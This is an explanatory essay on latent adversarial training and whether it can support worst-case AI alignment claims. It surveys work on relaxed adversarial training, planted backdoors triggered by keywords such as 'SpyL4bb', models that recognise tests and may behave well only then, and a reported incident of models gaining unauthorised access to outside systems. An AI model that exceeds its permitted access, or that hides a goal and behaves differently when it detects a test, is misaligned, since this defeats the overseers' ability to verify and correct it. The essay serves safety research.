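# Can Gradient-Based Latent Adversaries Support Worst-Case Claims About AI Alignment?

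## What a worst-case alignment claim says

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a method for making neural networks, the programs behind modern AI systems, behave well under hostile conditions. An automated search alters the numbers inside a network until it misbehaves, and further training then corrects the misbehaviour. LAT is part of AI alignment, the field of research on making AI systems act as people intend. It appeals to alignment researchers partly because they want to establish that a powerful AI system will never do anything catastrophic, even in situations that nobody can reproduce beforehand.

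A worst-case claim is a claim that a model (a trained network) never behaves unacceptably on any input in a stated set. An input is whatever text, images or other data the model receives. Most published figures about AI systems measure how often a model succeeds on a sample of tasks. A model can score extremely well on such a measure and still behave disastrously on a few inputs.

### Why a good average is not enough

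Developers train a network by adjusting it to lower its loss, a measure of how bad its outputs are, averaged over many examples. A failure a million times worse than an ordinary mistake, but that happens only once in a trillion uses, adds no more to the average loss than an ordinary mistake that happens once in a million uses. Training therefore does little to remove such a failure, and testers will probably never see it. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, starts from this problem and proposes a way to measure the probability of failures too rare to find.

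Developers can usually fix a rare software fault after it appears, but fixing it then is too late if the first failure is irreversible. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose proposals began this line of work, defines a catastrophe in *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) as an event too bad to allow even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He scores a learning system separately on the probability that it causes a catastrophe and the reward it earns if it does not, and no amount of reward makes up for a catastrophe.

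Christiano also counts a case as a failure only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision when faced with observations that people could fairly expect it to handle. A commenter on the post explained that no system could pass a test based on outcomes alone, because some environment could produce the disastrous observation whatever the system did.

Daniel Ziegler, who led the adversarial training team at the research organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two difficulties in alignment in Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The first is oversight, because people often cannot tell whether an AI system's action was good. The second is high stakes, which remain a difficulty even if oversight works perfectly during training. Good oversight may take too many resources to apply to every action in everyday use, so the trained system has to act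 correctly without it every time, or very nearly. Worst-case claims concern the high-stakes difficulty, but testing one still requires enough oversight to recognise a catastrophe.

### Malign failures and the standard of acceptability

Christiano limits the worst-case demand to malign failures, because demanding that a model never err would be hopeless. In a benign failure, the model performs poorly in a novel situation. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit the failure like a hole in a computer's security. In a malign failure, the model stays competent but acts toward a goal that nobody intended. Benign failures can do terrible damage where the stakes are high, but they do not systematically work against human interests. Christiano thinks that eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible, but that malign failures seem less likely and may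 be avoidable even in the worst case.

It is sometimes hard to separate an honest mistake from capable pursuit of the wrong thing. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches all available strategies for the one that best fits the prediction. A small error in the prediction is an honest mistake, but the search makes the system pursue the wrong thing capably. Christiano hoped to make the distinction clearer by building corrigible systems, which accept correction from their overseers, but he called this hope highly speculative.

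A worst-case claim needs a standard of behaviour, called acceptability. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) defines it by two conditions taken from Christiano. First, developers can be content if "the model always behaves acceptably, and achieves a high reward on average". Second, requiring acceptable behaviour every time must not "make a hard problem too much harder".

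Under these conditions, an honest mistake is acceptable. Nobody knows how to build a model that is never wrong, so a standard that forbade all mistakes could not be met. Such a standard is also unnecessary, because ordinary mistakes lower the average reward and normal training already works against them. A model that does nothing is acceptable too, because its low average reward shows that it is useless. Acceptability has to exclude only behaviour that training for a high average reward cannot be trusted to prevent. Hubinger suggests that acceptability might include corrigibility or the absence of deception. To use the standard in training, developers also need an acceptability predicate, which is a test of whether a model's behaviour in a given situation is acceptable. Nobody yet knows how to build one that is reliable enough.

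### Four strengths of claim

People who call a model safe may mean different things. These meanings are easier to tell apart with an example from the Alignment Research Center, an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Strength of claim | What it would mean for the assistant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
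| No failure on any input | No project description at all leads to a catastrophic suggestion | Nothing, if it is true |
| A bound on the probability of failure | For descriptions drawn from a stated source, the chance of a catastrophic suggestion is below one in a billion | Descriptions from other sources, and the remaining billionth |
| A certificate for a stated set | A proof covers every description in the set | Every description outside the set |
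| No failure found by a stated search | Testers spent 1,000 hours looking and found no catastrophic suggestion | Whatever the testers missed |

The rows do not form a simple ranking, because the claims differ in both what they cover and whether they allow exceptions. A certificate allows no exceptions but may apply only to a tiny set, while a probability bound can cover everything users are likely to type but still allow a disastrous failure.

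Checking inputs one at a time cannot establish the claim about every input, because there are too many. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible inputs of only 100 tokens. A certificate instead proves something about a whole region of inputs at once. This is very hard for large networks, and it requires a precise statement of what the proof should show.

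Search results are much easier to get, but their worth depends entirely on the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates this with records of past behaviour. The company had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its Claude models working on cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. That scan missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found nothing else as severe. The wider search justifies much more confidence, but its result still depends on the filter and covers only those transcripts, not inputs the models have yet to receive.

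AI companies do not currently make worst-case claims about their strongest models. The main conclusions of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are judgements of probability: severe and pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about is "very unlikely", and the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing the cybersecurity incidents. The evaluation group METR reviewed the report's argument about misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes this review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report. Such a review can test the reasoning behind a judgement of probability, but it adds no new evidence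 about how the models behave.

### What a record of safe trials can establish

The probability of failure can sometimes be calculated. Hubinger considers a model that has behaved acceptably in $n$ independent trials and asks how likely it is to behave unacceptably at least once in the next $m$.

Let $p$ be the unknown probability that the model behaves acceptably in any one trial. Before the testing, treat every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, an assumption known as a uniform prior. A model with a given $p$ passes all $n$ trials with probability $p^n$, so after a perfect record the plausibility of each value is proportional to $p^n$, and values close to 1 dominate. The chance that the next $m$ trials also go well is $p^m$. The average of $p^m$, weighted by those plausibilities, is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

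$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million safe trials, 10,000 further uses carry about a 1% risk of failure. If the model is used as many times as it was tested ($m = n$), the risk is about 50%. With a billion uses after the same million trials, it is 99.9%. Cutting the risk over 10,000 uses to one in a million would take about ten billion safe trials. Ziegler measures reliability in "nines", where 99.9% reliability is three nines, and each extra nine requires roughly ten times as much testing.

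Someone with good independent reasons to trust a model could object to the uniform prior and justify a lower figure. However, Hubinger reaches almost the same figure from a very different starting point, a model that conceals a hostile aim and misbehaves at random at a fixed rate. The model must misbehave rarely enough to pass testing but often enough to act in use. At the rate that maximizes its chance of passing $n$ tests and then misbehaving during $m$ uses, the probability that it misbehaves during those uses is $m/(n+m)$.

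The risk of disaster is much lower when people can recover from a failure than when the failure is irreversible. If disaster takes two unacceptable acts, Hubinger's numerical experiments suggest that the risk is roughly squared, so 1% becomes 0.01%.

This arithmetic requires $p$ to be the same in testing and in use. A model that can tell the two apart, perhaps by something as ordinary as the date, may have a different $p$ in each. Further tests, however many, then help estimate only the value in testing. Hubinger notes that a guarantee of independence therefore seems to require no detectable difference between training and deployment, when people actually use the model.

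Current models can distinguish tests from real use better than chance. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). The models' AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) detected the same distinction in the internal activations of six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each at the best layer. Even so, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test.

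Li and colleagues measured only the ability to spot a test, which doesn't establish a tendency to behave worse outside one. Even so, developers already discount some results because of this ability. Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2026, Anthropic again reported significant rates of test awareness, some of it unspoken, for Mythos 5.

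An AUROC of 0.89 also means that models still confuse the two settings fairly often. The Alignment Research Center thinks these mistakes could help identify a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Such a model will occasionally fail to recognize a test, so its probability of causing a catastrophe during testing should be higher than a harmless model's, even if no tester ever sees a catastrophe. A method that could estimate that probability without finding an example might distinguish the two models.

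### Adversarial training as a search for the worst case

Adversarial training searches for failures rather than waiting for them to turn up in random trials. In its ideal form, which Christiano described in 2016, developers run a learning system in every possible environment, add each catastrophic episode to its training data with a penalty, and repeat until no catastrophe remains. This process provably finishes for a competent learner, but the search is exponentially large. Christiano therefore replaces the search with a game in which a second learner acts as the environment and wins if it provokes a catastrophe. Once this adversary can no longer provoke one, the developers hope that the real world cannot either. Christiano saw serious problems with the approach and did not expect it to work alone.

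Neural networks allow a faster kind of search. A network turns its input into output through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to compute a list of numbers, called activations or latents, from the previous layer's list. Calculus gives the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if any one number in the system changed slightly. In ordinary training, developers use the gradient to adjust the weights and lower the loss, but an adversary can use it to change the input and raise the loss.

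Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two movements into one objective, for networks that classify images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, drawn from a source of examples $D$; $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L$ for the loss. The adversary picks a change $\delta$ from the perturbation set $S$, for instance all changes that alter no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum is the highest loss the adversary can cause on one image. For the outer minimum, the developer looks for weights that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average over the images ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average).

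Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts at a random point in the allowed set. It computes the gradient, moves every pixel a small fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and returns to the nearest allowed point if the step left the set. It repeats these steps until the loss levels off. The developer then trains the network on the altered image with the correct label.

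If the true inner maximum were small for an image, no allowed change could fool the network on it, which would be a worst-case claim about the set around that image. PGD finds only a local maximum, a point where no small step increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as good evidence that gradient methods would not find a much higher loss, but acknowledged that isolated, higher maxima might exist. Training against PGD therefore supports the claim that a strong, specified search found no failure, but does not prove that none exists. The search also often found failures. Against their strongest attacks, the best network for handwritten digits kept an accuracy of more than 89%, while the one for small colour photographs (CIFAR10) kept only 46%.

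The perturbation set is also harder to define for alignment than for images, where it can consist of small changes to familiar examples. A catastrophic input to an AI assistant may resemble nothing in its training data, and its developers may have no way to write it down. Christiano proposed letting the adversary work with stand-ins for such inputs. LAT does this by applying the change $\delta$ to the network's activations, so the adversary can look for misbehaviour without first finding an input that causes it.

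## How relaxed adversarial training became latent adversarial training

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that the adversary triggers, and some failures depend on inputs that nobody can produce in advance. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody has published. Suppose a model behaves well on everything except text that contains those primes. The model can recognise them with a single multiplication, but an adversary would have to find them first. Training would never expose the failure, which would happen once somebody published the primes.

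The same problem arises whenever a condition is easier to check than to bring about. The study notes on Christiano's work, *low vs high stakes alignment*, give the example of a blockchain (a public ledger that takes a lot of computation to extend) reaching a length that it will have by 2030 but that nobody could fake sooner. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adds a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody knew whether such a proof existed when Hubinger wrote this in 2019, so an adversary could not even have shown that the dangerous input was possible.

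### Describing an input instead of producing it

Christiano proposed to relax the adversary's task by letting the adversary offer a pseudo-input, which is a description of inputs it cannot construct, such as "an input that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048". If the model would behave unacceptably in the situation described, the developers penalise it as if the adversary had produced the input. According to the study notes, this is fair because a model with a built-in rule to do something terrible when it sees the solution to a puzzle deserves the penalty, even if nobody can solve the puzzle.

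Hubinger quotes two requirements that Christiano placed on pseudo-inputs. It must still be "easy enough" for the model never to behave unacceptably on them. If any pseudo-inputs expose unacceptable behaviour, it must also be easy for the adversary to find one.

These requirements conflict. A wider choice of descriptions makes a failure easier to find, but it also adds to the situations in which the model has to behave well. At the extreme, the adversary could offer "whatever inputs would make this model want to kill everyone". Every model fails on that description by definition, so the penalty would teach the model nothing. Christiano therefore wanted to restrict the form of pseudo-inputs, allowing "an input that contains X" but not descriptions like the one above.

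Relaxed adversarial training still trains a model against an adversary, but the adversary can describe an input instead of producing a real one. In ordinary adversarial training, developers run the model on the input and look at the output. They cannot run a model on a description, so someone has to work out what the model would do.

One way around this was to let the adversary alter the model's activations "in some reasonable way" and see whether that caused a catastrophe. According to *low vs high stakes alignment*, Christiano had already listed this in 2018 as one of several techniques for worst-case performance. The first detailed account of relaxed adversarial training used a different approach.

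### Hubinger's penalty and its overseer

Hubinger worked on the problem at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, and kept the descriptions but attached probabilities to them. Let $M$ be the model and $x$ an input, where $x \sim \text{deploy}$ means that $x$ comes from the inputs the model will meet in deployment. A pseudo-input $\alpha$ is a condition that an input can satisfy, so $\alpha(x)$ means that $x$ fits the description. $X_{\text{pseudo}}$ is the set of descriptions the adversary may choose from, and $C(M,x)$ means that $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$. The model's penalty $L_M$ is then:

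$$L_M = \max_{\alpha \in X_{\text{pseudo}}} P_M(\alpha(x) \mid x \sim \text{deploy}) \cdot P_M(C(M,x) \mid \alpha(x),\, x \sim \text{deploy})$$

The first factor is the probability that an input in deployment fits the description. The second is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on such an input. The adversary tries to find the description that maximizes their product.

To illustrate the weighting, suppose that one input in a billion will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and that the model has a 90% chance of behaving unacceptably on such an input. The product is 0.9 in a billion. Suppose also that one input in a hundred asks the model to move money, and that it behaves unacceptably on one in a million of those. That product is ten in a billion, so the adversary should report the requests to move money first.

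Hubinger began with a simpler penalty that only recorded whether the model was unacceptable on the chosen pseudo-input. That version needed a rule to exclude unfair descriptions, and it gave far-fetched situations as much weight as common ones. The version with probabilities gives a far-fetched description little weight because its first factor is tiny, so the rule matters less.

The product is the probability that an input fits the description and leads to unacceptable behaviour. It cannot exceed the total probability of unacceptable behaviour, and it equals that total only if the description covers all the failures. If a model has three unrelated triggers, each occurring once in a million inputs, the total risk is three in a million. A description that covers only one trigger accounts for a third of that risk. The penalty therefore measures the full risk only if the adversary can combine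 situations in one description.

The subscript in $P_M$ indicates that the probabilities come from an amplified overseer, $\text{Amp}(M)$, a more capable judge built with the model's help. In the simplest case, the overseer is a person who can consult the model while answering questions. The same overseer also serves as the adversary when asked which pseudo-input is particularly likely to lead the model into an unacceptable action. Some of the probabilities concern matters of logic, such as whether a proof exists, for which ordinary probability is poorly defined. Hubinger suggests instead asking the overseer for the fair price of a contract that pays a dollar if the model misbehaves in the described situation and is fully refunded if the situation never arises.

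An overseer that cannot factor RSA-2048 might still judge what a model would do if it saw the factors. Hubinger argues that a condition can affect the model's behaviour only if the model can test for it. An overseer that can draw on everything the model knows should therefore have a real chance of learning about the conditions that matter.

This places heavy demands on the overseer. Whenever it estimates that the probability of unacceptable behaviour is below a chosen limit, the true probability must be below that limit too. For every model whose true probability exceeds the limit, there must be a pseudo-input that would convince the overseer of the danger, and the adversary must be able to find it without much difficulty. Developers must also be able to find a good model that the overseer can confidently recognise as good.

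Hubinger considers this last demand the most critical. An overseer that stays uncertain about anything it does not understand will refuse to approve any model whose workings are hidden, even a good one. If the good models are all opaque, the method produces no usable model. So a good model must also be transparent, without becoming much harder to find or much less capable.

The oversight is also circular, because the overseer is partly made of the model it judges. Hubinger proposes including people in the oversight, at least at the start, and having a trusted earlier version of the model oversee later ones. If the earlier version finds a problem, it can search back through the intermediate versions for where the problem began, and developers can retrain from there.

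*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* concludes that the scheme depends almost entirely on transparency. The overseer needs to know more about the model than the model does, including how it would behave in situations that nobody can construct. Developers might achieve this by inspecting the finished network, rewarding transparency during training, or designing the network to be easier to read. Hubinger thought that some combination of these would probably be necessary, and that the scheme had little chance of working without a suitable transparency technique.

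The adversary is less essential than the overseer. Hubinger considered doing without one, since the overseer could estimate the total probability of unacceptable behaviour itself. An adversary helps because developers can require its findings in a form that is easy to check, and because its successes provide an extra training signal. LAT instead keeps an adversary and drops the overseer.

### The Surgeon and the Agent

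In 2022 Adam Jermyn proposed a version of relaxed adversarial training that was simple enough to program. The network being trained is called the Agent, and an adversary called the Surgeon edits its activations partway through a computation, for example by adding 5 to one neuron (a unit that holds a single activation). Developers then train the Agent to behave well despite the edits.

In the RSA-2048 case, the Surgeon would need to find the activations that change when the model recognises the factors, and set those activations directly while the model processes a harmless text. It could do this without knowing the factors. Jermyn compared the edits to intrusive thoughts. The Surgeon can make the Agent "think of" harming people when nothing in the input suggests it, and training teaches the Agent not to act on the thought.

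Jermyn suggested that the Surgeon could choose its edits by following the gradient of the loss, or by trying random changes and favouring those that did more damage. The Surgeon should be a simple program that people fully understand, like a fuzzer, which feeds altered data to a piece of software until the software crashes. If the Surgeon were a sophisticated AI system, it might have aims of its own, which would recreate the circularity in Hubinger's overseer.

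A Surgeon with no restrictions would always win. If the aim is a language model that never writes the word "kill", the Surgeon can force that word by changing the last layer, whatever the rest of the network has computed. Jermyn therefore proposed limits of three kinds:

- **Layer:** the Surgeon may not touch the last few layers.
- **Sparsity:** it may change only a fraction of the activations in a layer, perhaps 10%.
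- **Size:** no single change may be extreme.

These limits serve the same purpose as the form of pseudo-inputs in Christiano's proposal. Limits that are too loose violate the first requirement because no Agent can behave well under the edits, while limits that are too tight violate the second because the Surgeon cannot expose a failure that exists. Overly loose limits are easy to notice because the Agent keeps failing. Overly tight limits are much harder to notice because the Surgeon finds no failures, which is also what happens when the Agent is safe. Jermyn expected developers to find suitable limits by experimenting on small models, and suggested starting with strict limits and loosening them as the Agent improved.

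Jermyn's plan drops the description of a situation and the estimate of how likely it is. The advantage is that developers can run the network from the edited state and see what the model does, rather than having to predict it. But Jermyn did not think the method could rescue a model that had already become robustly deceptive, and wanted developers to use it from the beginning of training.

### The working algorithm

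The technique is older than Jermyn's proposal. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) thank Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for their posts, but they also cite work from 2018 that attacked the activations of image classifiers. Researchers in that tradition wanted to defend against small changes to images without using much compute. Casper and colleagues applied the technique to the alignment researchers' goal of dealing with failures that developers have not foreseen.

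LAT treats a network as two parts in sequence. The layers up to a chosen point, $f$, turn an input $x$ into activations $f(x)$. The remaining layers, $g$, turn those activations into an output, so the normal output is $g(f(x))$. The adversary adds a list of numbers $\delta$, one for each activation, and the output becomes $g(f(x)+\delta)$. The overall size of the change, $\|\delta\|$, may not exceed a limit $\varepsilon$. A common measure of size is the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Training then proceeds as follows:

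1. Take a training example with input $x$ and desired output $y$, and compute $f(x)$.
2. Run the rest of the network from $f(x)+\delta$, and use projected gradient descent, as Mądry and colleagues did with images, to find an allowed $\delta$ that raises the loss as much as possible.
3. Hold $\delta$ fixed and adjust the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on $y$.
4. Continue with further examples, searching for a new $\delta$ each time, because the network has changed.

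In practice, developers process many examples at once. With $i$ numbering the examples and $L$ standing for the loss, the objective is:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is untargeted LAT, because any edit that raises the loss counts as a success. Casper and colleagues also clip the edited activations to the range of the unedited activations in the same batch, which reduces the risk of pushing the network into a state unrelated to its normal operation.

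Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version for large language models (LLMs). Each example now has a harmful output $\tilde{y}$ as well as a desired output $y$. The adversary looks for the edit that makes the harmful output most likely:

$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

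The developers then train the network to produce the desired output under that same edit:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i^{*}),\, y_i\big)$$

Suppose a training prompt is a request for a message that would trick a neighbour into revealing a bank password. The desired output $y$ is a refusal, and the harmful output $\tilde{y}$ is the message. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each output as a single choice whose loss is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. The figures are again invented.

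Without edits, the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.99 and the message 0.001, so the loss on the message is about 6.9. To reduce this loss, the adversary repeatedly adjusts the activations for the words of the prompt, using the gradient at each step. After several steps, the message has a probability of 0.6 and a loss of about 0.5, while the refusal has fallen to 0.3. The text of the prompt does not change. The developers then keep the edit in place and adjust the weights until the refusal becomes more likely again. The next time this prompt comes up, the old edit works less well, and the adversary has to find another.

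An untargeted adversary is optimized only to make the refusal unlikely. It could succeed by making the model write the message, but a string of commas would work equally well. Training against attacks that produce commas may make the model more robust in general, but does little to help the model resist requests for fraud. A targeted adversary avoids this waste but needs an example of the harmful output.

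To make the procedure work, Sheshadri and colleagues edited only the activations that belong to the prompt, because the adversary and the model train on different answers to it. To keep the model useful, they either mixed in training on ordinary, harmless conversations or penalised the model for drifting from its original answers to them. Editing four layers spread through the network usually worked better than editing one, and they gave each layer its own limit.

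The published methods keep only some of Jermyn's restrictions. They limit the size of the edit, but their objectives do not limit how many activations it changes. In the experiments on harmful requests, Sheshadri and colleagues edited layers as late as the 30th of 32, close to the region Jermyn wanted to exclude from editing.

### What the working method leaves out

Each part of Hubinger's penalty has a much simpler counterpart in LAT.

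| In Hubinger's scheme | In LAT |
|---|---|
| A pseudo-input that describes a situation | A list of numbers $\delta$ with no stated meaning |
| An estimate of how likely the situation is in deployment | A size limit $\varepsilon$, the same for every example |
| An overseer that judges whether behaviour is unacceptable | A loss computed against answers chosen beforehand |
| Transparency tools that let the overseer understand the model | Gradients, which require no understanding |

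The missing description matters when the adversary succeeds. A developer who learns that a model misbehaves on inputs containing the factors of RSA-2048 knows what went wrong and can ask whether such inputs will ever appear. If they learn only that it misbehaves when several thousand activations shift slightly, they don't know what went wrong or whether any real situation would produce that shift. Casper and colleagues point out that real inputs usually cannot produce every possible state of a network's activations. They regard this as an advantage of latent attacks, because an adversary that isn't limited to known inputs may find failures that developers have missed. They use the edits to prepare models for unfamiliar inputs, not to protect them from an attacker who can edit activations.

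The size limit is a poor substitute for a probability. Developers could use Hubinger's weights to identify which failures deserve attention because they are likely to happen. A small $\delta$ keeps the activations numerically close to their current values, but it could represent a very improbable situation, and a large $\delta$ could represent a likely one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the edit is hard to interpret and hard to choose in a principled way. They also tried a distance measure that accounted for neurons' different ranges, and found no clear difference in the results. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits by trying a range of values.

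The judgement of what counts as unacceptable is now made before training, when the dataset is built. For their experiments on harmful requests, Sheshadri and colleagues used one language model to generate the requests, a second to write harmful answers and a third to write refusals. These pairs of answers and refusals defined bad and good behaviour during training. This works reasonably well for requests that a model should obviously refuse, but it provides no judgement about an action unlike any in the dataset. Hubinger wanted an overseer for that sort of case.

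LAT fits part of Christiano's original idea. It is adversarial training in which the adversary has an easier task than finding a real input, and developers can run it on a language model. But Hubinger's analysis does not apply directly to LAT, because its conditions for success concern an overseer that LAT does not have.

### What its developers claim for it

The two 2024 papers make fairly strong practical claims. Casper and colleagues present LAT as a promising defence against failures that developers have not explicitly identified. They reason that a network's inner layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form than its input does, so a harmful concept may be easier to activate there than through words or pixels. They add that LAT may help in "making stronger assurances of robustness in high-stakes applications", because an attack on the activations is a relaxation of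 an attack on the input. This suggestion about future use is the closest that either paper comes to the worst-case ambitions of Christiano and Hubinger.

Sheshadri and colleagues make a stronger claim about one problem, writing that their results suggest LAT "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". Hubinger and other researchers had posed this problem earlier in 2024 by building models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Their models behaved harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and adversarial training sometimes strengthened the backdoor instead of removing it.

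Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each model gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret keyword, such as "SpyL4bb". The team assumed that a defender would know roughly what the harmful behaviour looked like but not the keyword. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. The adversary used DPO with the labels reversed to find edits that made the model prefer the harmful answer, and the team then trained the model to prefer the harmless answer while those edits were applied. LAT removed the backdoors much more effectively than DPO alone.

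This is good evidence that LAT can weaken a planted backdoor without the trigger. If a planted keyword is a fair substitute for deception, that is more than Jermyn had hoped for from late training. But "solution" is too strong a word. The five models were not the Sleeper Agent models, and their triggers were short keywords, not facts about the world such as the year. The defenders also had examples of the general kind of harm to look for, which they might lack if a model had developed a hidden aim by itself. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and Sheshadri and colleagues found that the choice of data, layers and edit size strongly affected the results. They also say that their experiments support, but do not confirm, the idea that LAT removes the mechanism behind a harmful behaviour. If the mechanism survives, some other input might still activate it.

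## The argument for a guarantee, and whether training covers deployment

Weakening a planted backdoor is useful, but a worst-case claim needs an argument that no failure remains. The method suggests such an argument, with four premises. A "state" here means all the activations that one input produces at the layer under attack.

1. Coverage: every state that an input can produce in deployment lies in the set that the adversary searches.
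2. Search: if that set contains a failure, the adversary finds one.
3. Acceptability: the adversary's loss registers every unacceptable behaviour as a failure.
4. Attainability: training can remove every failure in the set and still leave a useful model.

Suppose developers train until the adversary finds no more failures, which is possible by attainability. Suppose also that some deployment input $x$ still makes the finished model behave unacceptably. By coverage, the state $f(x)$ lies in the searched set. By acceptability, the behaviour there is a failure under the loss, so the set contains a failure. By the search premise, the adversary would have found one, but it found none, so no such input exists.

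The conclusion follows without anyone having to know what $x$ is, as in the RSA-2048 case. But the premises must be true of the finished model. Training changes both the layers that compute $f$ and the layers after them, so a state that was inside the searched set halfway through training may be outside it at the end.

### What survives when a premise is only nearly true

Suppose a deployment input falls outside the searched set with a small probability $\eta$. If the other premises hold, the model fails on any one input with probability at most $\eta$, and at least once in $m$ uses with probability at most $m\eta$. If one input in a million falls outside the set, the risk of any failure in 10,000 uses is at most 1%. This probabilistic bound applies only to the source of inputs for which $\eta$ was estimated.

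An adversary that can miss failures supports only the claim that a stated search found none. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of unacceptable behaviour that the loss detects.

Attainability can fail because training stops while some failures remain. LAT minimises the worst-case loss around each training prompt, averaged over the prompts, so the average can be low even when a few prompts have a high loss. If the average is $\bar{L}$ and no loss is negative, the share of prompts with a worst-case loss of $t$ or more is at most $\bar{L}/t$. With an average of 0.01, up to 1% of the training prompts could still have a worst-case loss of 1.

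It is possible to train for something between the average prompt and the worst one. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduce a method called WARDEN that gives more weight to the prompts on which the adversary does most damage. Leaving out a term that stabilises training, the objective is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_n)\le r}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[L_\theta\right]$$

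$P_n$ gives each of the $n$ training examples the same weight, $Q$ is any other way of weighting them, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ departs from equal weights. When $r$, the limit on this divergence, is zero, the result is the ordinary average. When $r$ is large enough, $Q$ can put all its weight on the hardest example, so a low value rules out more hidden failures than a low average does. But $Q$ can only reweight examples in the dataset, so WARDEN does not account for prompts that are missing from it.

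### Regions around familiar prompts

The searched set in LAT consists of regions around the states of training prompts. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, the set is:

$$S = \bigcup_i \{\, f(x_i)+\delta : \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the settings of one LAT run. The adversary had 16 gradient steps to find edits with an $L_2$ norm below 6.0, and it edited the embeddings (the numbers that first represent each token) and three later layers. These settings define a region around each harmful prompt in the dataset, but we can't tell from them where deployment prompts will fall.

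Taken literally, the coverage premise fails for every deployment prompt whose length matches no training prompt. An edit changes the numbers for each token in a prompt but adds no tokens, so no region around a 20-token prompt contains the state of a 200-token prompt. This gap might not matter much in practice if robustness spread well beyond the regions where developers trained for it.

Early evidence from image classifiers was discouraging, because a network's resistance to attack did not carry over to slightly altered images. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked the handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD. The attack succeeded on 9.7% of ordinary test images. The team then reduced the contrast of the images by 10% and added a little grey. The network still classified 98.5% of these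 images correctly without an attack, but the attack now succeeded on 82.5% of them, even with a tighter limit on the changes to each pixel.

Zhang and colleagues call such inputs blind spots. They checked whether a developer could detect blind spots by measuring how far the inputs' activations lay from those of the training images, but the distances hardly changed. Two defences with mathematical certificates had similar blind spots, because developers could optimise the certificates only around a limited set of training images.

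A defender of LAT could reply that language models might generalise better, since one edit to the activations may stand for many prompts. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give some theoretical support for this by studying continuous adversarial training, a close relative of LAT that edits only the embeddings. They prove an upper limit on the average error that an attacker can cause by changing real inputs, and the limit falls as the edits allowed in training get larger.

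The proof applies to linear transformers that fit linear relationships, and these are much simpler than language models. The limit also includes a constant that larger edits do not reduce, and the test problems come from the same source as the training problems. So the theorem helps explain why training on edited embeddings protects against attacks on real inputs, but it doesn't address prompts from an unfamiliar source.

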